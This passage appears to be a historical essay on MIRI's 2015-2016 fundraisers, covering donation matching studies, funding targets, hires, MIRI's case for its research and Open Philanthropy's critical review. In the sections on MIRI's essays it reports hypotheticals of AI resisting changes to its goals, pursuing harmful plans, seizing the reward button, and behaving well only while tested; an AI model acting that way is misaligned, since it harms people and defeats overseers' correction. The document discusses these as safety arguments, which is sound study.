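In the other experiment that Kuhn trusted, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman sent appeals to 15,000 people for Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota, offering to add 25% or 33% to each gift. The match did not increase the number of people who gave, but by Kuhn's calculation their gifts were 42% larger. In a study of students in Zurich, matching increased donations at first and reduced them later, but Kuhn gave this study less weight because of its statistical problems. He advised against matching above one to one. He also recommended that charities test their own schemes, because most of the experiments used impersonal letters, while many matches in effective altruism spread by word of mouth.

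Other experiments have made matching look less attractive, at least where donors are fairly well off. For *Matched Fundraising* (2010), Huck and Rasul wrote to 14,000 regular visitors of the Bavarian State Opera about a charitable project. Matching increased the total including the backer's money, but people gave less of their own. Huck, Rasul and Shephard extended this work in *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes* (2015), sending 25,000 letters to compare different ways of using a lead donor's money. In a later overview, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck advised charities to announce large gifts they had already received and to reserve matching for people who could not otherwise afford to give. He reported that matching had raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, and attributed this to poor donors being much more sensitive to price.

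MIRI's donors were probably closer to the operagoers than to the people in Kyrgyzstan, so this later work supports MIRI's decision to drop matching. Kuhn also ran a small survey on alternatives to matching, and reported in *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching* that fundraisers which did not multiply anyone's gift seemed to work just as well, because they kept the urgency and gave people stronger evidence that others were donating. None of this persuaded charities in general to stop matching. In *FarmKind's Illusory Offer*, jefftk (2024) complained that the effective altruism movement had refused to use matching early on, but that it had steadily crept back because it was effective.

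### The five targets

Instead of offering a match, MIRI gave donors more information about how it would use their money. MIRI (2015) described five targets for a six-week drive and said that donors would collectively decide how quickly the organization grew.

| Target | Research team | Runway | Main plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 6 to 8 | 12 months | Hire the best candidates from summer programmes |
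| $500,000 | about 10 | 12 months | Hire type theorists, invite visiting scholars |
| $1.5 million | as fast as sustainable | 12 months | Recruit mathematicians worldwide, make better job offers |
| $3 million | no number given | longer than 12 months | Conferences, retreats, programming tournaments, better equipment |
| $6 million | several groups | no length given | Pursue very different approaches to AI alignment |

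The first two targets were the most precise. MIRI had three full-time researchers when the drive opened, and two more were due to start by September. It could already pay for these five for about a year. With $250,000, it would hire one to three more and still have about a year of funding. It would choose them from people who had attended its summer workshops or its Summer Fellows Program, a training course in alignment research it had designed with CFAR.

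The $500,000 target would pay for roughly ten researchers. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) called this about the largest team the organization could build in the near term without recruiting much more actively. MIRI argued that a bigger team would have more time for basic research and for turning results into peer-reviewed papers. The target would also make two further projects possible.

One was in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science. In some programming languages based on it, a program's type can express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type counts as a proof. MIRI wanted to use such a language to study programs that reason about other programs like themselves, a problem it had so far worked on mostly with equations on whiteboards. This requires a program that can take in another program written in the same language and check that its types are correct.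 MIRI knew of nobody who had fully managed this in Agda, one such language, and planned to hire one or two specialists to build the tools. It thought the tools might also help people who write secure operating systems, for example by letting a program that checks software verify its own replacement.

The other project was a visiting scholar programme. MIRI would pay professors' summer salaries while they worked with its staff on problems of common interest, and would also invite a few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. It hoped to get advice from established academics and to interest their departments in its open problems.

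Donors could later check plans like these, which was the main advantage of the new design over the matching challenges, whose plans were uncosted. The plans for larger sums were less definite. MIRI's *Target 3* (2015) explained that some of the $1.5 million plans would begin at around $750,000. They included hiring a "research steward", someone with enough technical ability to interest rising mathematicians and AI researchers in MIRI's work. MIRI did not say how many researchers it would employ at this level or above.

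The higher targets were also very large for an organisation of MIRI's size. In August, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million. The third target was about one and a half times that budget and the fifth about six times, while MIRI's best drive until then had raised $400,000. MIRI admitted that some of the targets were ambitious. They may have been useful mainly for showing the occasional very rich donor that MIRI could use a much larger gift.

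### Questions and gifts on LessWrong

Soares also posted the appeal on LessWrong, under the username So8res (2015), as *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* Its least definite promise was that MIRI would start a new research team if it raised $6 million. Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the forum, asked what approach that team would take.

Soares replied that MIRI had not chosen among several candidates. The team would still work on AI that people program, rather than on alternatives such as copying a human brain in software. It might take up an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted to reduce the problem to making reliable predictions about human behaviour. Or it might choose projects that would appeal to people already working in AI or computer security, to build better connections with academia. Soares asked which approaches Wei Dai thought most promising.

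Wei Dai answered that artificial neural networks looked likely to become the first form of general AI. He wrote that several teams were working on how such systems could learn human values, but nobody was studying what would happen if one became very powerful while its values still differed somewhat from ours. He also wanted someone to work out how to teach such a system to do philosophy. Another reader was sceptical and said the confidence in neural networks gave him déjà vu.

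A donor considering a very large gift would have learned from this exchange that MIRI did not yet have a research plan for the $6 million target. MIRI started work on a different approach without reaching that target. By July 2016 it had a second technical agenda, on advanced machine learning, which it credited to its researcher Jessica Taylor. This was much less than the separate team MIRI had described, but it was closer than MIRI's existing work to what Wei Dai had asked for.

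Other readers mainly reported their gifts. One gave $25,000 and expected another $6,000 from an employer, which MIRI would count towards the total. Another gave $540 to help reach the type-theory goal, and a reader on the EA Forum wrote that having several targets made it easier to think about the effect of a donation. The last two responded to the targets as MIRI had hoped, though they are only two people.

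The drive still had one small match. A donor called DeevGrape, who had already given about $15,000, offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001. He said he was unlikely to give this money soon otherwise, and hoped this was counterfactual enough for the sceptics. Five people took up the offer.

### The result

MIRI passed its first target with four weeks left and its second with about one week left. On the morning of the last day, 31 August, MIRI (2015) reported a total of $543,373, already more than any of its previous drives had raised. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* reported a final total of $631,957 (which MIRI later corrected to $632,011) from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. The drive ended about $868,000 short of the third target and below the $750,000 at which some of the plans for that target would have begun.

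The last-day figures suggest that MIRI could create urgency without a match. The fundraiser added $88,584, or 14% of its total, after that morning's count, though some of this may have been earlier donations that took time to arrive. The drive still had a closing date, and many people evidently waited for it.

The 2015 total is reasonably comparable with those of earlier years, because the usual backers' money counted in both the old matching drives and the new one. The 2015 drive raised 58% more than the summer 2013 drive, and much more than the $340,000 that MIRI gave as the average for its summer drives over the previous five years.

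MIRI considered the new format a success. The drive raised a record amount, but it is hard to tell whether the format helped, because there was no comparison group and much else had changed since the summer of 2014. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the risks of AI much better known, and Musk's gift had shown that wealthy people were willing to pay for work on them. MIRI also received an anonymous gift of $219,000 in 2015. If it came during the summer drive, the other donors gave about $413,000 in total, only a little more than the previous record.

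### The hires that followed

In its update on the last day, MIRI announced three new full-time researchers. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had helped found CFAR and had worked as an algorithmic stock trader, would start the next day. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer and one of the backers of the winter 2012 match, would join in the autumn. Scott Garrabrant would join at the end of the year, after finishing his doctorate in mathematics. He had attended the Summer Fellows Program, so he was the kind of recruit MIRI had described in its first target.

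The drive did less to move MIRI towards a team of ten than the announcement of three hires that summer suggested. Before the drive raised any money, MIRI had said that one new researcher would start on 1 August and another on 1 September. Taylor joined on the first date and Critch on the second, so Critch was almost certainly one of the five researchers MIRI could already afford. Bárász then deferred joining, first until 2016 and later to an unspecified date. By the start of 2016, Garrabrant was the only full-time researcher MIRI had added to the planned five.

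MIRI entered 2016 with six full-time researchers, up from three at the start of 2015, which it described as doubling the team. Under its fundraising targets, however, six was the lower end of what it had planned to do with $250,000, and it had raised two and a half times that amount. MIRI had given itself a year to reach ten, but it did not catch up in the following months. In its July 2016 review, it explained that it had put less emphasis on growth in the first half of that year to settle in the people it had.

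Soares had told donors during the drive that MIRI would soon need more money to hire more researchers. The outcome suggests that suitable people were at least as hard to find as money, as they had been in 2014. The targets had also made it easy to overlook a financial reason for caution, which was that a single drive could pay for new researchers for a year, but their salaries would continue after that. In January 2016 MIRI estimated that a team of about ten would require close to $2 million a year by the middle of 2017, well above the most it had ever raised in a year.

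After the drive, MIRI used some of the money to start paying its research associates, who worked at other institutions and had mostly been unpaid collaborators. They included Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, and Garrabrant was one of them before he joined full time. A count of full-time staff understates how much research the drive supported. MIRI had not listed paid associates among its plans for the $500,000 target.

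MIRI carried out both projects it had listed there, but in reduced or altered form. By July 2016 it had advertised for a type theorist but expected to fill the position only after its next few research hires. In the meantime an intern, Jack Gallagher, was writing the code, and MIRI had held a workshop on the subject in April. The visiting scholar programme became a three-week series of talks and discussions. Instead of paying a handful of professors to stay for the summer, MIRI hosted more than fifty researchers for shorter visits, including the prominent AI academics Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich.

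## How the 2015 appeal argued for MIRI's research

MIRI used the five targets to show donors what it would do with their money, and made the case for that work separately, in about a dozen essays posted between 1 July and 28 August 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI News* (2015), Soares wrote them with his colleague Rob Bensinger, who also took readers' questions.

Together, the essays argue that AI smarter than people will probably arrive and will be dangerous by default. They also argue that mathematical research can make it safer, that this research should start long before such AI exists and needs money now, and that MIRI is the right organisation to do it. A donor could accept the first claims and still give nothing to MIRI, and most of the objections readers raised were about the later ones.

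### Why smarter-than-human AI might be dangerous

In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares set out four claims he usually took for granted: people have a general ability to solve problems, machines could come to have much more of it, the decisions of such machines would shape the future, and the results would not be good by default. He responded to at least one opposing view on each claim.

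Some people, including Robin Hanson, have argued that there is no general intelligence, only a collection of specialised abilities. Soares replied that people readily master subjects their ancestors never encountered. Others thought intelligence was so complicated that programming it would take centuries. Soares answered that the human genus split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, so evolution can't have added anything extremely complicated since then. This doesn't show how hard it would be to reproduce what evolution had already built. Soares thought the basic components might go back to a mouse-sized ancestor, and that recent progress in AI made it hard to believe that programming a mouse's intelligence would take centuries.

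Of his claims, Soares was least certain that AI systems would gain control over the future. One objection is that a machine would have to trade with people, as everyone else does. Soares agreed that a machine built to collect stamps would probably begin by earning money to buy them. But he argued that it would have a reason to keep trading only while trade got it more than taking what it wanted, and a machine with a large technological lead might do better by taking.

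The last claim is about goals. A very intelligent system could work out what people want without acting on it. Soares imagined a machine programmed to carry out whatever plan it predicts will cure cancer. If the quickest plan involves kidnapping people for experiments, the machine has no reason to reject that plan. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal, because the change would delay the cure.

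Each of these claims depends on the ones before it, so a donor's doubts compound. Someone who was 80% confident of each claim, given the earlier ones, would be about 41% confident of all four. That would be enough to justify worrying about AI, but funding mathematical research would need further argument.

### Why MIRI started with simplified problems

Soares gave that reason in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were far simpler than the real one. It then kept those that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

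Soares's main example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The example leaves out ethics and limits on computing power, and chemists can say exactly what diamond is (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others). Even so, he said, nobody knew how to write the program.

Comparing this problem with one that unlimited computing power does solve makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a machine receives a score after each action and is designed to get the highest score it can. In principle, it can test every program up to some length as an explanation of what it has observed, discard those that don't fit, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It then takes the action for which they predict the best score. It doesn't need to know what happens inside these programs, because its only goal is a high score.

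This doesn't work for diamonds, because they don't come with a score. The machine has to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. It also has to keep identifying them if it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles and rebuilds the model without atoms as basic objects. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamonds, but the machine would then be trying to get the button pressed, and a clever enough machine might find an easier way to do that.

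Soares did not expect anyone to run the solution to such a problem. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play it perfectly. A program that could beat the world champion came more than four decades later. It did not search every possible game, but its designers used ideas from the theory. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematics would help the designers of AI in the same way, whatever kind of AI they built.

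He admitted that this last hope was the controversial part. His examples, which also included probability theory and the theory of computation, show that theory can come decades before a technology and still prove useful. They do not show how often this happens, because all of them are successes and he did not try to count the theories that turned out to be useless. Chess also had fixed rules before Shannon began.

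The sharpest criticism came from Jacob Cannell, who expected brain-like neural networks to lead to general AI. He thought that assuming unlimited computing power could send researchers after the wrong problem, because practical intelligence consists largely of good approximations. He also wanted to test early systems in simulated worlds, select the safest designs and repeat the process as they became more capable. (Another reader objected that a system which depends on people has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour in a test is only weak evidence.)

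Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions and would be astonished if the answer did not involve a lot of statistics. He wrote that programmers in the 1970s could also have said that reasoning under uncertainty would always need a large set of special rules, but researchers then found general methods that replaced many of them. Cannell answered that those methods had replaced the old rules in only a few fields, whereas neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

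Soares expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain how an AI system builds its picture of the world. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to have trained a large neural network for a long time without knowing how it worked. Cannell did expect neural networks, but like Soares, he thought their builders would understand them in some detail. Cannell was right about neural networks, but their builders have understood them much less than either man expected. This supports Soares's worry about the danger but not his view of how AI would develop.

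Another reader argued that the diamond problem did not meet MIRI's own requirement that others be unlikely to work on the problems it chose. The reader reasoned that a practical AI would have several models of the world and would need to keep its concepts consistent across them. Anyone building general AI would have to solve this problem, so ordinary AI researchers would probably solve it without MIRI.

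### How a program could trust its successor

MIRI's technical agenda, which became known as Agent Foundations, covered several such problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein divided the work on reliable systems into models of the world, decision theory, reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, and "Vingean reflection", or how a system can trust one more intelligent than itself. Vingean reflection includes the problem on which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had made some progress in 2013.

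Suppose a program acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. To approve the replacement, it must prove that whatever the new program does will be safe. It can easily show that the new program will act only after finding a proof in T. It then needs one more step:

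if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.

T can't prove this in general, although it looks harmless. If S stands for "this action is safe" and □S for "T proves S", the missing step is □S → S. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T, if it includes ordinary arithmetic, can prove □S → S only when it can already prove S. If T could prove the step for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and a proof of safety wouldn't show that the action is safe.

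The old program can therefore verify that the new program's actions are safe only by proving each one safe itself. It would have to work through the new program's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something faster or smarter. It could instead give its successor a weaker set of axioms that T can prove reliable. But the successor would then have to weaken the axioms again for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

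This relates to the danger because AI systems may one day design other AI systems. If a small error in a system's goals could be catastrophic, a guarantee that the original system is safe is not worth much unless it also covers the systems that follow. But no practical AI system worked by proving that its actions were safe, and engineers normally judge new software by testing it. MIRI would reply, as it did about chess, that the theory should give designers concepts to use, not a program to run. Even a donor who had followed all the logic would have had to take this on trust.

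The question had come up in June, when Soares took questions on the EA Forum shortly after becoming executive director. Someone asked how MIRI could make its work relevant without an advanced AI to test it on. Soares compared this to asking the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov about the chances that probability theory would be useful before he had worked out what "chance" meant. The comparison explains why MIRI couldn't estimate its chance of success, but it gives donors no reason to think that the chance was high.

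Wei Dai asked whether MIRI's work might be irrelevant, or even help someone else build a dangerous AI. Soares accepted that a better theory of reasoning would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He said he would rather have ten years until advanced AI and systems built on solid theory than twenty years and systems built on "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He also thought that nearly every path without such research ended badly, so MIRI's ideas would mostly bring forward disasters that would have happened anyway. His answer depends heavily on that pessimism, because someone who thought AI would probably turn out well without MIRI would have more to lose from speeding it up.

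### Why start early, and why give in 2015

In MIRI's *When AI Accelerates AI*, Bensinger argued that even if advanced AI was decades away, safety researchers shouldn't wait until they knew what it looked like. He conceded that the earlier people start, the more likely they are to work on the wrong thing, but argued that starting too late would be much worse. He also warned that progress might speed up just when safety researchers needed time. For example, AI could help with AI research, a theoretical breakthrough could solve several problems at once, or investors could put in much more money as the systems improved.

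Bensinger thought that handing the safety work to AI as well would take a special effort, because AI would probably be able to help make systems more powerful before anyone could trust it to make them safe. A later essay, *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, gives another reason not to wait, which is that basic conceptual research can take years and can't be done ten times faster by hiring ten times as many people. These arguments support doing some safety research early, but they don't favour MIRI's kind over research on the systems that already existed.

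In *MIRI Fundraiser*, Soares argued for giving money straight away, writing that he would very likely take "$10M today over $20M in five years". He expected large funders to enter the field, which would make each later dollar less important. He also thought researchers were only beginning to decide what AI safety should be about, so a larger MIRI could influence them more in 2015 than in 2018. Without that influence, they might spend the new money on short-term problems such as driverless cars.

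If Soares's comparison was right, donors who expected to earn less than about 15% a year on investments, the rate at which money doubles in five years, should have given at once. His prediction about funders held up, since Open Philanthropy began supporting MIRI the following year. His claim that MIRI could use the money quickly held up less well. In June he had said that MIRI was short of talent, not money, although he expected that to change by the end of the year. In July he said that MIRI lacked the funds to grow as fast as it could. The slow hiring after the fundraiser suggests that his June statement was more accurate.

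One reader of the July essay had given $50 the year before and $100 the previous week, and was considering a larger gift. They felt unable to judge MIRI's research and wanted to see more support from mainstream AI researchers first, but realised that a donation would do less good once that support came.

MIRI's own essays gave this donor reasons both to give now and to wait. In *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), Bensinger advised anyone who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait for the academic world to respond, which he thought would probably take a year or two. If the value of a gift declines steadily, the figures in Soares's comparison imply that waiting two years would reduce it by about a quarter. A donor who thought there was a good chance that experts would find the research useless could reasonably accept that loss in order to find out.

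### Elon Musk's $10 million

Another reader summed up the July essay as saying that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but not to grow even faster, and doubted that this was a need. The reader also asked whether MIRI was getting a large share of Musk's money and, if so, why Soares had not mentioned it. Someone, apparently Bensinger, agreed with the summary except for the word "need", which Soares had not used, then listed the grants and explained that MIRI had announced them in an earlier post.

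MIRI received $299,310 of the about $7 million that Musk and Open Philanthropy had just awarded through the Future of Life Institute, or a little over 4%. The $250,000 for MIRI's research was the fourth-largest project grant, but it came to only about $83,000 a year, roughly 8% of MIRI's annual budget.

MIRI would also receive an unspecified part of two grants to other researchers. MIRI said that Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute had won $227,212 to develop, with help from Jessica Taylor, programs that learn what people want from their often irrational behaviour. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge had won $36,750 to study self-reference in a program that checks mathematical proofs, together with MIRI's Benja Fallenstein. Kumar's project was closely related to the problem of trusting a successor, so at least one outside funder had considered this kind of work worth a modest grant.

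Bensinger argued that Musk's money mostly paid for particular people to carry out particular projects, not for a group to follow a long-term research programme. He knew of no organisation except MIRI that even claimed to specialise in early technical work on alignment. Soares had also defended the value of smaller donors in the June discussion, saying that ten people giving as much as MIRI's most generous "earning to give" supporters would bring in as much each year as the Thiel Foundation. These answers show that MIRI could not live on the new grants, but whether donors should make up the difference still depended on how good its research was.

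### Why MIRI?

Maxwell Fritz, a trader, put this point to MIRI after reading Soares's *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015). He accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI had the right people or the right approach. He noticed that MIRI liked to quote famous people who worried about AI, and asked it to say which of them believed in MIRI. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, asked what MIRI could do that Google couldn't, and complained that MIRI published its own papers without peer review.

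MIRI (2015) answered the question about Google in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* Soares said that companies worked on making existing systems more capable and reliable, and that academics mostly avoided speculation about general AI because their field had often promised too much. When he described MIRI's problems to people in industry, some called them important, some said a solution sounded impossible, and others asked why anyone would need one. All of them said they were not working on these problems and asked him to tell them if MIRI found an answer.

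A donor could not check these private conversations. Even if Soares reported them accurately, they show that MIRI had little competition, not that its problems mattered. Experts may leave a problem alone because they have overlooked it or because they think it is a bad one, and two of the three reactions Soares described were sceptical.

Bensinger counted seven peer-reviewed papers since Soares and Fallenstein joined MIRI in early 2014. MIRI had published the seven papers of its technical agenda itself to have them ready for the Puerto Rico conference in January. It had since presented one at a leading AI conference, a smaller conference had accepted a shorter version of another, and a third would appear in a book. The other four mainly explained research problems, so MIRI was submitting related results for review instead.

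Those reviews are weaker evidence than they look. Reviewers had more than once called MIRI's results interesting but rejected the papers because the connection with AI seemed too strange, so MIRI began submitting versions with much of the material on that connection removed. Reviewers who accepted these versions had judged the mathematics but not the claim that it would make AI safer, which donors most needed an expert to judge.

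A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* tried counting citations instead. The eight papers on the list had 46 in total, 14 of them from MIRI itself. That is a poor record, but the papers predated the new technical work and were mostly about forecasting, strategy and enhancing human intelligence, so it is weak evidence about the research donors were paying for in 2015.

MIRI could also point to recognition of its ideas. A standard textbook cited Yudkowsky, and MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reported that the list of research priorities from the Puerto Rico conference drew extensively on MIRI's work. Anyone could confirm both by looking up the references. The endorsements from well-known people were less independent. Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn had all supported work on the risks of AI, but they were also MIRI advisers.

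Donors could also count researchers hired and workshops held. Soares tracked these himself, along with papers and results by people outside MIRI, partly because he considered progress on the central problems "a very fuzzy metric". Open Philanthropy later reported that its specialists, too, had found MIRI's impact hard to assess.

Another questioner in June had noticed that people new to effective altruism often went from worrying about AI to giving to MIRI with very little thought. Soares said this had not been his experience. Several potential donors had asked him which group most needed money, and in 2014 MIRI had sent some of them to the Future of Humanity Institute because its need was greater. This is a good sign of MIRI's honesty, which a donor could have tested by asking the same question.

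### The appeal to effective altruists

MIRI posted its last essay, *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), a few hours before the Oxford session of that year's main effective altruism conference. It opened with the question of what could bring MIRI together with GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity. Some people doubted that the two belonged together. Twelve days earlier, in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), jefftk had imagined a newcomer who saw money going to "death-by-evil-robots" instead of malaria bednets and decided to warn people away from the movement.

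Peter Hurford had made a more careful argument against "unproven causes", and a reader raised it with Soares in June. Soares argued that nobody in 1942 would have called a proposal to study how to contain nuclear reactions speculative while physicists were working on the bomb, and that companies were now spending billions of dollars on making AI more capable. Hurford replied that "unproven" had been the wrong word. He meant that he preferred causes in which people could experiment and quickly learn whether their work was succeeding. Unlike the physicists of 1942, who could experiment on nuclear reactions, MIRI had no smarter-than-human AI on which to test its mathematics.

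## Winter 2015 and autumn 2016: a larger budget and a missed target

MIRI began another fundraiser in December 2015, four months after the record summer drive. It again set several targets and offered no match of its own, but this time it was raising money for growth that had already started. Its 2016 budget was $1,825,000, nearly twice what it had spent in 2014. MIRI allotted $700,000 to existing researchers, $150,000 to new ones, $475,000 to administrative staff, $250,000 to running costs such as rent, and $250,000 to workshops and other events.

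| Target | What MIRI would do |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | Continue all its current work and keep its runway steady in early 2016 |
| $450,000 | Keep growing, with more time for academic outreach and less for fundraising |
| $1 million | Recruit much more actively and start new research projects |
| $6 million | Try several different approaches to AI alignment |

A poker player known as Ferruell independently offered to match up to $50,000 in gifts made to MIRI through Raising for Effective Giving, an organisation that raises money for charities, largely from poker players. He had offered the match to Russian players first, and about $30,000 had come in by the time MIRI's supporters heard about it.

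After the drive closed, MIRI reported $351,298 from 175 donors, more than twice the first target but about $99,000 below the second target of $450,000. In its July review, MIRI (2016) lowered the figure to $328,148. MIRI had said it might skip its next summer fundraiser if it reached the second target, and it skipped that fundraiser despite falling short.

### A budget of $2 million a year

Soares was pleased with the result but told donors that MIRI's income was still too low for its plans. MIRI had taken in about $1.3 million in 2015. A team of ten would need $2 million a year by mid-2017, so MIRI would have to raise its income by more than half in eighteen months.

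The gap was smaller than Soares had thought. By July MIRI had revised its 2015 income up to $1,584,109, including $80,480 that it could spend only on AI Impacts. Most of the increase came from gifts outside the two drives, which Soares had put at $150,000 and MIRI later put at about $467,000. MIRI had still spent $1.65 million, slightly more than it received, and some of the year's income, such as the anonymous gift of $219,000, was unlikely to recur.

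MIRI and Stuart Russell had jointly won a new $75,000 grant from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, but it hardly helped MIRI's budget because most of the money would pay for a postdoctoral researcher at the university. The researcher would study how to design AI systems that have no incentive to deceive or resist people who want to correct them.

MIRI received two larger sums in 2016. Blake Borgeson gave $300,000. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, along with a detailed and mostly unfavourable assessment of the research MIRI was asking donors to fund.

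### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI in 2012, was now Open Philanthropy's executive director and one of three people whose views shaped the decision. The others were Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for grants on AI risks. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work, preferably by newer staff, because they wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI sent five papers and results.

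Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. These probabilities should be logically consistent. If a calculation can't output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of the two outcomes should add up to no more than 1. They should also reflect observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a program should expect 3 to come up as often as 8, even without a proof. MIRI had found a method for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible.

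Its newest result, logical induction, met both requirements. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a claim on a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for each claim that a later digit of π would be 3. A trader could profit by selling these claims, because only about one in ten would pay out. Logical induction sets prices to prevent any trader with limited computing power from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, so the price must settle near 10 cents. The method is far too slow for practical use.

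Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, but Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote their own assessments. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of the three finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

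The reviewers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on how one proof-checking system could trust another, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the overall output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the institute published too little, and he and his colleagues were still unconvinced now that it had papers to show.

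Most of the advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy was less sure of this judgement than of its view that MIRI had made limited progress. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

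### Why it gave anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this because of the review, but thought it could have justified any annual sum from nothing to $1.5 million. It chose $500,000 largely to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing all of MIRI's plans.

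Open Philanthropy gave mainly because the review might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and if it was better than it looked, MIRI would have trouble finding other funders. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from the new machine learning agenda, and thought that MIRI would bring more people into the field without drawing them away from more useful jobs.

Other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others took an interest, and had helped CFAR get started. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. But it also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers less willing to work on AI safety.

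The grant was therefore good evidence that a well-informed funder valued MIRI as an organisation, but not that the funder valued Agent Foundations. Donors who specifically wanted to fund that research had more reason to hesitate after reading the review.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, it called the reviews "generally negative" and linked to them. It argued that two of the criticised papers were more important than the reviewers could have known, because they had led directly to logical induction. Soares found the criticisms reasonable, agreed with some, and thought the rest would take a longer conversation to resolve.

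MIRI's director replied to the reviewers in detail in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016) and published predictions he had made beforehand. He had given only an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would call one of the papers good, and 20% for another. His predictions make the reviews less surprising but don't count against them, since someone who writes a weak paper can also predict a poor review. Soares later said that he had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers revealed little about MIRI's abilities. Its staff had understood him to mean only that the outside reviews would reveal little, and they gave more weight to their own advisers' reviews than he expected.

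### One drive in the autumn

Ten days after announcing the grant, MIRI opened its only fundraiser of 2016, which ran from 16 September to 31 October. It was trying a single autumn drive instead of its usual summer and winter ones, mainly to spend less time raising money over the year. It asked people who normally gave in December to pledge early, and counted their pledges towards the total.

MIRI had seven technical research staff, with two more due to join, and eventually wanted between 13 and 17 (MIRI, 2016). It expected to spend $2 million to $2.2 million in 2017 and had about 14 months of runway. It set three targets that were fairly close together, whereas in 2015 it had described a different version of the organisation at each funding level.

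| Target | Amount | What it would allow | Implied yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $750,000 | Growth as planned, with some caution | $1.52 million |
| Growth | $1,000,000 | Riskier hiring and more outside researchers | $1.83 million |
| Stretch | $1,250,000 | Faster growth with at least a year of runway | $2.14 million |

The last column is calculated from MIRI's assumptions. MIRI expected four-fifths of the year's donations to come from the drive and one-fifth from other gifts. It also expected $80,000 from the Future of Life Institute and thought Open Philanthropy would probably renew its $500,000 grant. On these figures, only the stretch target would have covered the 2017 budget. At the basic target, MIRI would have had to take roughly $500,000 to $700,000 from its reserves.

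MIRI was optimistic to assume that the 2016 drive would bring in four-fifths of the year's donations. In 2015 the drives had brought in only about two-thirds, even though MIRI held two that year, one of them in December. If MIRI had assumed the same share for 2016, it would have expected about $630,000 from the drive, given the yearly donations behind its basic target.

### What Soares told effective altruists

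In *Ask MIRI Anything* (2016), which invited questions from effective altruists, MIRI called the autumn 2016 fundraiser its most ambitious to date. This was true of the minimum it asked for, which was three times the first target of summer 2015, but the highest target that summer was $6 million.

Soares also wrote an appeal on the EA Forum, in which he tried to explain his disagreement with Open Philanthropy. One reason, he thought, was that MIRI was more pessimistic about making advanced AI safe with methods like those in use in 2016. He argued that people could align only a small fraction of all possible designs for a smarter-than-human system with human interests, and that even these designs would not be safe until someone had done the work of aligning them. Soares wanted the first general AI to use one of the alignable designs, and thought this unlikely unless its designers understood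 how it reasoned and how its reasoning served its purpose.

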